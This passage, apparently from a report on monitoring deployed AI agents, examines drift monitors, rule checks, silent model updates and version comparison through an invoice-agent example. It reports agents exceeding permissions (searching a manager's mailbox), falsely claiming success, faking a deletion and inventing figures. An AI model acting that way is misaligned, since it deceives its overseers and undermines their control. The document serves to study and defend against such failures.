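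Drift can also begin well before it does any harm. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) studied agents in small firms and found that when an agent was under pressure, its database queries drifted in every run, but its actions drifted in only about one run in seven. An agent could retrieve a list of several hundred people it wasn't allowed to contact without writing to any of them. A monitor that records only completed actions would detect little of this drift.

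### When the harness drops an instruction

Some drift starts in the harness. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long run the harness replaces older steps with a summary. The summary usually keeps the state of the work, but it may leave out a rule that the user gave at the start.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents still follow rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, after the harness summarises their history. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, never broke a rule while it was in their context, but they broke the rules in 30% of runs after the history was summarised. When Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of runs, and it never did so when the rule was added back to the same summary. Every scenario included a request that conflicted with the rule, so the 30% isn't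 an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary work.

The agent could lose the accounts department's tax instruction in this way. If the department asks for the sum "including tax" and the harness summarises the run after 30 invoices, the agent may add up net amounts at the end. A drift monitor would probably miss the error, because opening files and adding numbers are normal steps for this agent. A simpler remedy is to keep standing instructions out of the summary and add them back in full afterwards. In Chen's tests, doing this after every summary eliminated the violations.

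### Unusual runs and wrong runs

A drift monitor measures how unusual a run is, and the department wants to know whether the sum is wrong. The invoice agent could produce any combination of the two:

| | Right sum | Wrong or missing sum |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | The agent opens 40 files and adds them up | The agent does the same with last year's price list |
| Unusual run | The file server is slow, and the agent has to open three files twice | The agent tries to open one file over and over |

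Harmless but unusual runs seem to be common. Liu and colleagues found at least one of LivePlan's warning signs in 78% of ordinary runs on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three models. The same models solved 50% of the tasks on average. Even if every failed run showed a warning sign, 28% of all runs, or more than half of the successful ones, showed one and still solved the task.

Intervening in a run can do harm. In one case, LivePlan detected at step 14 that an agent had spent a long time reading code, and the advice it passed on was correct. The agent began editing, but later undid one of its correct changes and submitted an incomplete patch. In a run without LivePlan, the same agent kept reading until step 24 and then wrote a patch that worked.

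Wrong runs that look ordinary are harder to study because the monitor doesn't flag them. Naagarajan and Streif examined 660 customer service runs, in which most failures happened because the agent stopped early and handed the customer to a human. They fitted several detectors to successful runs only. Measuring how far a run's text was from normal text gave an AUROC of just 0.55. Counting the steps gave 0.72, because failed runs tended to be longer. Even this rule was unreliable, since transcript length predicted failure in airline tasks but not in retail ones. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) likewise reports that the faults its detectors missed closely resembled normal behaviour.

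A run can reach the right result in the wrong way. *PrefixGuard* checked 265 customer service runs that had passed their tests and found that 21 had broken one of five company rules, for example by changing an order whose status no longer allowed it.

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, found far higher rates in a stress test that offered agents a tempting shortcut in every task. For example, an agent asked to draft an email might search a manager's mailbox for useful details, although the contact record it already had was enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task in 92% of its runs but stayed within its permissions in only 43% of these successful runs. On 86% of the tasks the researchers analysed, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so the shortcuts were rarely necessary.

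A monitor that learns from successful runs will treat searches through somebody's mailbox as normal if more than half of those runs include one. An agent that stays within its permissions may then seem unusual. Before using the runs as examples of normal work, someone would have to check how the agent reached its results, as well as the results themselves.

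## Checking a run against its own records

If the invoice agent loses a carry and reports €60,880, its steps look normal, so a drift monitor won't detect the error. A short program can still find it by adding up the 40 amounts again. This rule check doesn't need examples of normal runs, access to the model's internal states or a second language model, but someone has to write the rule.

### Rules for the invoice agent

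Suppose the harness saves the list of files in the folder, every tool result, the agent's notes and its answer. A programmer in the accounts department could then write these checks:

A monitor can check an agent's run after every step. It flags "unexpected form" if a tool result is not an invoice, a price list or an error message, and "no answer" if the run has taken more than 200 steps.

when the agent reports a sum:
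    for each file in the folder:
        if the agent never opened it successfully:
            flag "missing invoice"
    for each amount in the agent's notes:
        if it is neither in a tool result nor a price times a quantity:
            flag "no source"
    total = sum of all invoices the agent opened, including tax
    if the reported sum differs from total:
        flag "wrong total"

if the agent also enters the sum in the payment system:
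    read the entry back
    if it differs from the reported sum:
        flag "not entered"
```

The six faults from the invoice example would raise these flags:

| Fault | Flags |
|---|---|
| Wrong addition | Wrong total |
| Skipped invoice | Missing invoice |
| Invented figure | Missing invoice, no source, wrong total |
| Endless loop | No answer |
| Outdated price list | None |
| Misread request | Wrong total |

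The skipped invoice passes the total rule, because the 39 invoices the agent opened add up to €60,690. The invented figure fails three rules, because the agent never managed to open the file, no tool returned €1,250, and the invoices it opened add up to €60,333 instead of €61,583.

The rule for the total catches the misread request only because the programmer knew to include the tax. The program misses the outdated price list because it uses the same old prices as the agent. *Grading the Graders* (2026) notes that recomputing a result can confirm that the calculation was done correctly but not that the answer is right.

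The source rule needs some care. *AgentLTL* (2026) states a strict version as a formula,

e ∈ out(τ) for every e in ent(a),

where ent(a) is the set of names, file paths and numbers in the answer a, and out(τ) is the set of those that the tools returned during the run τ. Applied to the invoice agent's answer, this would flag the correct sum, because €61,880 doesn't appear on any invoice. Dubey therefore also accepts arithmetic combinations of tool results. But a rule that accepts too many combinations is useless. There are about a trillion ways to select some of 40 invoices (2^40), and at most 6.2 million different sums up to €61,880, counted in cents. If the rule accepted the sum of any selection, most large invented figures would match one by chance.

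### Dubey's results

Dubey tested rules like these on agents that had to make certain tool calls and report a total. Recomputing the total caught 60% of the failed runs. Adding a coverage rule, which checks that the agent made every required call, raised this to 96%. Neither rule flagged any of the 63 sound runs, while the drift monitor flagged 11 of them. With only 63 sound runs, the two rules' false alarm rate could still be up to about 5%, by the rule of three.

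Dubey had written the rules after inspecting failures in these same runs, so the result may be too favourable. The unchanged rules did almost as well on 120 new runs. Recomputing the total caught 54% of the failures, and both rules together caught 93%, with no false alarms in 64 sound runs. The rules missed four of the eight runs with hallucinated figures. They also caught all 110 failures of a Llama model without adjustment, but that model had only ten sound runs on which to measure false alarms.

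Invented figures were rare in ordinary runs, so Dubey provoked some. The rules caught all 26, mainly because a total that includes an invented amount doesn't match the tool results. Tracing figures to their sources caught only about six of the 11 runs with invented inputs on its own.

Other rules can flag a problem before the agent answers. One of Dubey's rules compared each tool result with the forms that the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 sound runs and 46% of the runs with corrupted content, nearly always within one step of the fault. It missed the rest because corrupted content can have a valid form. A five-line rule that checks whether a run ended with an answer caught all seven of the natural failures in which the agent stopped without giving one.

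The tasks suited these rules very well because the required calls were known in advance and the answer followed from their results by arithmetic, which gave the record a lot of redundancy. An agent that made every call and added up the results correctly could get little else wrong. The agents also used small, old models that often made arithmetic errors. A stronger agent with a calculator would make fewer of these errors, so the rules would probably miss a larger share of its failures. Nobody could write a total rule for a request to pick the most suitable supplier.

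### Repairing flagged runs

An alarm is more useful if the agent can then correct the error. Dubey took 55 flagged runs with wrong answers, returned each one to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, and let the agent continue from there. The harness added a message in every condition except the control, where the agent simply tried again.

| Message to the agent | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
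| None | 16% |
| Use the calculator | 28% |
| Check the work again | 36% |
| Which rule failed, with the figures | 36% |
| Which rule failed, without figures | 45% |

After a correction for testing several messages, only the 45% result was reliably better than plain repetition. Giving the agent the figures didn't help, although 26 of the 55 messages with figures contained the right total. With only 55 runs, the difference between 45% and 36% could be chance, but the result suggests that the agents recovered by redoing the work rather than by copying an answer.

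Across all 120 runs in this part of the study, naming the failed rule raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. Unlike unaided self-correction, it didn't turn any correct answers into wrong ones, because the rules flagged only wrong answers.

Trying again doesn't help if the tool is broken. In a smaller test, where the drift monitor raised the alarms, repeating the work fixed four of five runs in which the agent had changed its goal, but no run with a loop or a chain of tool errors. Trying again wouldn't help the invoice agent with a damaged file either. In such cases, the harness can only stop the run and ask a person for help. In Dubey's test, a limit on repetition stopped loops after 10 steps, where they had previously gone on for 30.

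### Valid calls with wrong arguments

Gurram (2026) had much less success with a rule-based monitor in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*. The agents answered questions and carried out requests with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. In some runs, Gurram replaced one argument in the agent's first tool call with a wrong value that the tool would accept. For example, an agent that asked for the weather in London got the weather in Manchester.

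Changing a call raised the error rate from 52% to 75% over 1,085 pairs of runs, where one run in each pair had the changed call and the other did not. When the changed call ran without an error message, the rate rose from 26% to 71%. It was rare for an agent to notice the wrong city and repeat the call.

The monitor had two rules for withholding an answer. The error rule applied after two tool errors, and the number rule applied if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. The error rule fired on 3.2% of 374 runs with a changed call and on 3.5% of the same tasks without one, so it did not detect the changed calls. The number rule is no better suited to detecting them, because a number returned by a changed call, such as the temperature in Manchester, still came from a tool.

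The monitor wasn't much use against other errors either. It withheld GPT-4o-mini's answers on 186 tasks whose correct results Gurram could compute. In a separate run without the monitor, the same model got 100 of these tasks wrong. Withholding 186 answers at random would be expected to catch 130 wrong ones. Some of the gap comes from variation between runs, but part of the problem was the badly written number rule, which treated list numbers and parts of dates as figures that needed a source.

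Dubey's rules compared each run with a description of what the task required, and checked for missing calls and wrong totals, which contradict that description or the tool results. Gurram's monitor had no such description and checked for error messages and unsupported numbers. A valid call for the wrong city produces neither, since the answer agrees with the tool results and contradicts only the request.

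The record therefore contained the evidence, because the request was for London and the call was for Manchester. Gurram suggests comparing the arguments of each call with the request. In a replay of old runs, such a rule separated the changed runs from the others, but Gurram treats this only as a direction for future work, because the experiment had created exactly the mismatch that the rule detects.

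The invoice agent could make a similar mistake by opening February's folder when the department asked about March. It might then open every file, add up the amounts correctly and report a sum in which every figure has a source. The run would also pass the coverage rule if the rule took its list of files from the folder the agent chose. To catch the mistake, the programmer would have to write a check that takes the month from the request.

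Gurram also found that agents reported tool results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. This was largely a fault in the harness. In 462 of 469 runs in which no tool ran, the model had written a call and a final answer in the same response, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call. Gurram's monitor couldn't detect this, because there was no tool result to compare the answer with. A coverage rule could detect it, because the required call is missing. A better solution is to change the harness so that it rejects any answer that comes with an unexecuted call.

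### False reports of completion

Some errors can be found only by checking the system the agent was supposed to change. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to cause trouble for agents with real email accounts. One researcher told an agent a secret by email and later asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its local email program and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the message still there.

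The agent could have made the same report whether or not the message still existed, but the contents of the mailbox would differ. The check would have to look at the provider's copy, because the reset had removed the agent's own email setup and the local program would have shown no message either way.

A false report can also cause further errors. In a case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent booking flights clicked through a website and reported success without looking at the resulting page. It then created two events in a real calendar, with flight numbers and the status "confirmed". Anyone checking the calendar later would have found what looked like independent evidence of a booking.

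Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents falsely reported success in 9,876 simulated customer service runs by eight models. The agents claimed success in 45% of their failed airline tasks and 48% of their failed retail tasks, but only 3% of their failed phone support tasks. The simulated customers in phone support could check their own phones, which may have exposed false claims before the conversation ended. But this was the only set of tasks like this, and it had just 15 false reports, so other differences between the tasks could also explain the low figure.

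Language models that read the transcripts were poor at telling false reports from real successes. Five models, given various instructions, reached an AUROC of at most 0.64, and giving them the full task specification didn't help. They tended to take a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work. Simple classifiers trained on labelled runs did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. But when one flagged 10% of the runs, half its alarms were false. Advani therefore recommends checking the state of the system directly where errors would have serious consequences.

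The newest agents still falsely report success. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra control simulated robot arms. Opus ended 82% of its failed runs by claiming success, and Astra ended 71% that way. *CodeActionBench* (2026) reports much lower shares for another set of robot tasks, 27% to 34% for Opus and 15% for Astra. Its agents had to state explicitly whether they had succeeded, and many runs hit a limit before the agent could claim anything.

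In the study by Bai and colleagues, agents made most of their false claims without taking a final look at the scene. A language model that received only the last camera images from such a run recognised 70% of Claude's false claims and 81% of GPT's. These images showed the outcome itself, whereas the models in Advani's study read agents' descriptions of their work and the tool results. The percentages don't include false alarms, so they don't show how reliable such a check would be overall.

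Checking each action is not enough to show that the whole task succeeded, because a robot can place every domino successfully and still leave them too far apart to knock each other over. Bai and colleagues added rules that used a robot's sensors to test whether it had grasped or placed an object. Their results matched human judgments in 89% of cases. Reporting failed actions to the agent lowered the share of failures that it claimed as successes from 87.5% to 81%, but the agent completed no more tasks.

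The payment rule for the invoice agent has a similar limit. Reading the entry back can show that the payment system rejected the sum or stored it with a missing digit. But if the department owes €61,880 and the agent enters €60,880, the stored sum matches the entry, so the rule passes and the department pays €1,000 too little.

### A table with too many rows

If an error makes the data implausible, a rule can detect it without a description of the correct result. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a system in which agents write programs that process tables. After each program runs, a monitor checks the resulting table against fixed rules, without calling a language model.

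In one task, an agent had to compute the average of a measure of magnetic activity from three files of hourly readings. The files had no column names, so the program used the first line of data as names. It then joined the tables on the wrong columns. A join combines every row of one table with every matching row of another, so two tables of 100 rows produce 10,000 rows if all rows match.

The program ran without an error message, and its output looked like an ordinary table. But the table had grown 260-fold, which broke the monitor's rule against more than fivefold growth. Another rule flagged a jump in the share of empty cells. The system was testing the program on a sample of 100 rows, so the monitor flagged the problem before the system processed the full files. The system then rewrote the step to handle files without column names, and the next attempt passed.

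The rule applies to many tasks because it relies only on how tables normally behave, not on knowledge of magnetic activity. It is also crude. If a faulty join duplicated one of the 40 invoices, the table would grow by 2.5%, far below the limit, and the department could pay a supplier twice. A lower limit would catch this but would also flag joins that are supposed to add rows. Khurana set the limits by trying them on 30 tasks. The warning for lost rows, for example, starts at 30% because many programs remove some rows for good reason. Khurana chose the magnetic activity task as an illustration, so that one case doesn't show how often the rules catch an error.

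### The cost of writing rules

Rules take almost no time to run. Gurram's monitor needed about 7 microseconds per run, compared with 3.6 seconds for the language model. Dubey's results with Llama suggest that rules also don't depend much on the model, so unlike a drift monitor or a probe, they could stay unchanged when the accounts department switches models.

Most of the effort goes into deciding what to check. For the invoice agent, a programmer could write the rules in an afternoon, but an agent that handles many kinds of requests needs a description of what each kind requires. These descriptions can be wrong. Gurram audited the sequences of supposedly correct calls that came with the simulated tasks and found that 360 of 945 contradicted the request. A coverage rule based on these sequences would have flagged agents for doing what the user asked.

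Language models can write the rules too. In Khurana's system, a model specifies for each step which columns the table should have and whether the number of rows should rise, fall or stay the same. This saves work, but a model that misreads the request may repeat the mistake in the rule, as agents do when they write their own tests.

Rules therefore share a weakness with test suites: somebody has to foresee the error. But a rule can check batches that aren't in the test suite. Suppose the department discovers that the agent once used last year's price list. It can add that batch to its test suite to see whether a new version of the agent still makes the mistake there. It can also write a rule that flags any price list without this year's date. The rule would apply to every future batch, including ones whose right total nobody knows. But it depends on the list having a date, and it would pass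 a list from January even if the supplier had raised its prices again in June.

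## Detecting changes in behaviour between versions

An agent that adds up invoices well in March may do it worse in April. This can happen even if the accounts department has changed nothing, because the provider may have replaced the model without changing its name, or altered a prompt or a setting, or a software update may have introduced a bug. The department may also have started giving the agent different work. Unlike drift within a single run, such a change can affect every run from the first step, so the new runs all look alike. Detecting it requires comparing the agent's present behaviour with its past behaviour.

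### Updates without notice

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially affects what users get. A provider can change the model, its instructions, its content filters or the rule that decides which model answers a request. Some model names don't refer to a fixed version. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind the name several times. All nine providers in the study also offer model names that include a date, but none publishes anything that would let an outsider confirm that the model now running is the one used in the published safety tests.

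Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025) sent hourly requests to 189 online model services for more than four months to see how often models change. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to stay the same. When they asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

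Users may find it hard to tell whether a model's behaviour changed because of an update or by chance. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write a database function that passed all their tests. The next day, the function failed a test for safe encoding. They suspect an unannounced change, but they also found that the same prompt could pass in one run and fail in another.

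### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

| In effect | Change | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Less reasoning by default | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
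| 16 to 20 April | An instruction to write less | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first change lowered the default effort from high to medium, because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and in April the company reversed the change.

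Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has access to its reasons for each edit. To save computing costs, Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The bug caused the program to delete it again on every later turn, leaving only the latest block. The agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

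The third change added a line to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in its final answer, unless the task needed more detail. This line, together with other changes to the prompt, made the agent's code worse.

### Why the tests missed them

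Neither Anthropic's own use of the product nor its test suites reproduced the problems at first. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline, and early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and everyday use by staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. When it later had its models review the faulty code changes along with the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't.

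Several weeks of testing had shown no sign of harm from the instruction to write less. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A suite can easily miss a drop of that size. Suppose an agent solves 80% of tasks, and developers test the old and new versions on n different tasks each. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

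√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n).

By a common rule of thumb, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 standard errors. With 500 tasks per version, that difference is a drop of about 7 percentage points. Detecting a drop of 3 points requires about 2,800 tasks per version.

Anthropic now runs a broad test suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might make the agent less capable also get a trial period and a gradual release. More staff will use the exact public version, and automated code reviews will have access to more of the related code. The company says it was able to find the problems because users sent feedback and posted reproducible examples.

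### Signals that might have moved earlier

Anthropic doesn't say whether any automatic measurement gave an earlier warning, so the following is inference. The agent probably reasoned less per request after 4 March and probably wrote shorter messages after 16 April. Anthropic intended both changes, so an alarm about them would have added no new information, and neither the amount of reasoning nor the length of messages measures whether the code got worse.

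There were better opportunities to detect the bug. A forgetful agent may reread files or repeat tool calls, and a program can count these repetitions without having the correct result to compare against. The bug also prevented Claude Code from reusing text that Anthropic's servers had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. A sudden rise in newly processed text might therefore have revealed the bug.

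An overall average could still have hidden the bug's effect. Suppose one session in ten resumes after a long break, and the bug raises the share of repeated tool calls in those sessions from 5% to 10%. The average over all sessions rises only from 5% to 5.5%. Comparing resumed sessions with the others would make the increase obvious, but somebody has to think of making that comparison.

There is little evidence on how well such monitoring works in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. Only nine evaluated it in a live system, and 45 gave no formal evaluation.

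### Comparing two versions

Chauvin and colleagues detected changes with about the shortest request possible. They sent a model the letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate even if the model stays the same, partly because servers process many users' requests together. The researchers therefore averaged them over several requests and calculated

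S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|,

where a_i and b_i are the averages for token i in the earlier and later replies, and n is the number of tokens. To see whether S could be due to chance, they pooled all the replies, repeatedly split them into two random groups and recalculated S. If only 1% of the random splits give an S as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

This method had an average AUROC of 0.915 in tests on small models that the researchers had deliberately altered. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost 14 cents a year. However, only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers' models, supply the probabilities the method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a similar method that needs only the output text.

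Sending an "x" directly to Anthropic's models would probably not have revealed the problems with Claude Code, because the changes were in Claude Code and related products. Anthropic found that its service for other companies' programs was unaffected. Detecting changes in a harness requires comparing versions of the whole agent.

The accounts department could do this by keeping a fixed set of old batches and running each new version of the agent on them. The share of batches with a different outcome is

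D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_(t+1)(x)],

where x is a batch picked at random from the set and g_t(x) is the outcome from version t. Someone has to define what counts as a different outcome. For invoices, this could be a different sum, however the agent writes it. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, likewise recommend reporting drift between updates when evaluating a deployed system.

D doesn't show which version is better, but it limits how much accuracy on these batches can have changed. As long as the right answers stay the same, a batch can go from right to wrong, or the reverse, only if its outcome changes. Therefore

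|accuracy of new version − accuracy of old version| ≤ D.

If the old version got 90% of the batches right and D is 4%, the new version gets between 86% and 94% right.

Running both versions on the same tasks also helps developers who have the right answers. If 10% of tasks change between pass and fail, the standard error of the difference in scores is about √(0.1/n), where n is the number of tasks. About 870 tasks are enough to detect a drop of 3 points, compared with 2,800 per version when each version gets different tasks.

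### How often an unchanged agent disagrees with itself

Suppose the old and new versions report different sums for 24 of 200 batches, so the disagreement rate D is 12%. If two runs of the old version also differ on 18 of the 200 batches, or 9%, the other 3 points could be chance.

Studies of changing models often don't measure how much one version's answers vary when a test is repeated. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites one that does, a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In repeated tests of the same version, answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

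Comparing D with a baseline for the old version alone can miss a drop in accuracy. For example, the old version might report the right sum for a batch half the time and the same wrong sum otherwise, so two of its runs differ with probability 0.5. If the new version always reports that wrong sum, the old and new versions also differ with probability 0.5. D is then no higher than the baseline, although accuracy on this batch has fallen from 50% to zero.

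Running the new version twice as well solves this. For a batch with two possible sums, let p and q be the probabilities that the old and new versions report the first one. Then

D − (D_old + D_new)/2 = (p − q)²,

where D_old and D_new are each version's disagreement with itself. In the example, this is 0.5 − (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, so the change is visible again.

Kaplan's own instrument measures dispositions, such as whether a model accepts being stopped, rather than mistakes in ordinary work, but it shows how to establish a baseline. Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each of two dispositions, had another model rephrase each question in six ways, and put all of them twice to two small open models and to versions of them that had been trained further. On one disposition, the two sets of answers from the same version typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically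 significant in 2 of 40 cases, as expected from a test with a 5% false alarm rate.

Kaplan also calculates that the test could reliably detect a shift of about 3 points when a model's answers varied little, but that the shift had to be 6.5 to 11 points when they varied more. Halving the detectable shift requires four times as many questions. Moving the same model to another server changed the results by up to 3 points, so small differences between tests on different days may not come from a change in the model.

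A test under one setting can also miss a change that appears under another. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and then tested whether it turned down resources and powers it didn't need. When the model reasoned before answering, it turned them down only 1.2 points less often than a version trained on correct advice, which is within the noise. With reasoning switched off, it turned them down 30 points less often. Kaplan didn't test providers' updates, but companies do change how much a model reasons, as in the Claude Code case.

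### When a right answer becomes wrong

Now suppose the agent receives orders that list only net prices and has to add the tax. It has always used the rate of 19%. Then the government raises the rate to 20%, but nobody updates the agent's instructions. Here is the same order before and after the change:

| | Rate of 19% | Rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Net prices in the order | €52,000 | €52,000 |
| Sum reported by the agent | €61,880 | €61,880 |
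| Right sum | €61,880 | €62,400 |
| Share of changed outcomes, D | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 0% |

As with the undated price list, the agent does exactly the same work in both cases, so every measure that doesn't use the right answer stays the same. The limit on the change in accuracy doesn't help either, because it assumes the right answers don't change.

In machine learning, *concept drift* is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a closely related problem, in which the change involves something a model can't pick up from its text.

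Behaviour can also change without any loss of accuracy. D may be large because a better model corrects many old mistakes. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five checks while the diversity of its outputs fell 6.5-fold. An alarm based on diversity would have correctly detected this change, but it would not have shown whether accuracy had changed.

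Many failures escape automatic monitoring. Bajaj classified 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent, meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The share among all AI incidents may differ, because most never become public.

### Estimating accuracy without answers

Some methods try to estimate accuracy itself, using old cases with known answers and new cases without them. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved when this is possible for an arbitrary classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Even with complete knowledge of the old cases and the new inputs, its accuracy can be determined only if further assumptions fix how the right answers depend on the new inputs. Researchers commonly make one of two assumptions:

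- *Covariate shift*: the mix of inputs changes, but the chance of each right answer for a given input stays the same. The new inputs must also be of kinds that occurred before.
- *Label shift*: the mix of right answers changes, but the inputs that go with each right answer look the same as before.

Suppose an agent pays invoices that look ordinary and holds back those that look unusual. Of 1,000 old invoices, it paid 830, including 20 faulty ones, and held back 170, including 90 sound ones. Its accuracy was therefore 89%. This month, 31% of invoices look unusual.

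Under covariate shift, an unusual invoice is as likely to be faulty as before. Perhaps some suppliers have adopted a new layout. The expected error rate is

0.31 × 90/170 + 0.69 × 20/830 ≈ 18%,

so accuracy has fallen to about 82%.

Under label shift, a larger share of invoices is faulty, but 10% of sound invoices and 80% of faulty ones still look unusual, as in the old data. If f is the new share of faulty invoices, then 0.1(1 − f) + 0.8f = 0.31, so f = 0.3. The error rate is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 13%, so accuracy is 87%.

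Both estimates follow from the same data, and the data can't show which is right. If the rules for a valid invoice have changed, both may be wrong. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance commonly assume covariate shift.

Garg and colleagues also proposed a practical method, *average thresholded confidence* (ATC). If a model got 90 of 100 old cases right, ATC sets a confidence threshold that ten of the 100 fall below. If 25 of 100 new cases fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 75%. In tests on images and text, ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. It would fail completely on the tax example, because the agent's confidence wouldn't change and the estimate would stay at 100%.

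### How the estimates fare on language models

*Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) tested ATC on nine small language models and ten sets of maths and science questions, using some sets to fix the threshold and estimating accuracy on the others. The median error ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points, depending on the uncertainty score. An error of 8 points may be acceptable for finding a model's worst subjects, but it would hide a drop like the one in Claude Code.

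They also trained a small classifier on several features of the token probabilities. Its average error was 3 to 15 points, depending on the model, when it was trained on one very easy and one very hard set, and 9 to 19 points when it was trained on two sets of medium difficulty. Its estimates for a whole set could be accurate even when it was close to chance at identifying individual wrong answers, because its mistakes partly cancelled out. On ordinary conversations, where another model's ratings replaced right answers, the method worked well for only four of the nine models.

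*Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) tests whether a model contradicts itself. For example, one might ask a model who was First Lady when the Second World War ended, then ask separately who was President at the time and who his wife was. Models whose direct and step-by-step answers agreed more often were also more accurate. This relation, fitted on eleven models, predicted a twelfth model's accuracy with an average error of 3.0 points. But fitting it required correct answers to questions from the same collection, and anyone who has those can mark the twelfth model's answers directly. The result doesn't show that the relation holds for work without an answer key.

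Agreement is also unreliable when the work itself changes. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement can then rise even when the answers are consistently wrong, and that confidence may stop tracking accuracy. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports better results with a method that adjusts a model's confidence without needing the right answers. When the language of maths problems changed, the method's calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities, although its mathematical guarantee no longer applies after such a change.

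A small number of correct answers can make monitoring safer. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human verdicts with many from a language model. When the researchers gave the monitored model harder questions, the combination raised the alarm sooner, and false alarms stayed below the target of 15%. In the tax example, a language model that still assumed 19% would approve every wrong sum, so the warning would have to come from the few orders that a bookkeeper had checked at the new rate.

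## Acting on alarms and combining checks with tests

An alarm alerts the accounts department that something may be wrong with a run. A person or program then has to decide what to do, and should base that decision on how likely the alarm is to be real.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 batches of invoices and gets 50 of them wrong. A monitor like Dubey's, with 54% detection and 17% false alarms, would raise about 189 alarms, but only 27 of them, or one in seven, would be real. In general, if a share q of runs fail and a check has detection rate d and false alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

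qd / (qd + (1 − q)f).

The share of alarms that are real falls as the agent improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 sums are wrong, the same monitor flags about five of them and 168 correct ones, so only about one alarm in 32 is real. A better agent therefore needs a check with fewer false alarms.

Dubey's rule of recomputing the total detected 60% of errors and raised no false alarms in 63 sound runs. At that detection rate, it would flag 30 of the 50 wrong sums, and perhaps no right ones. But 63 runs are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of nearly 5%, at which the rule would also flag about 45 right sums and only 40% of its alarms would be real. To be confident that nine in ten alarms are real, the department would need a false alarm rate below about 0.35%. By the rule of three, showing this takes roughly 850 sound runs without a false alarm.

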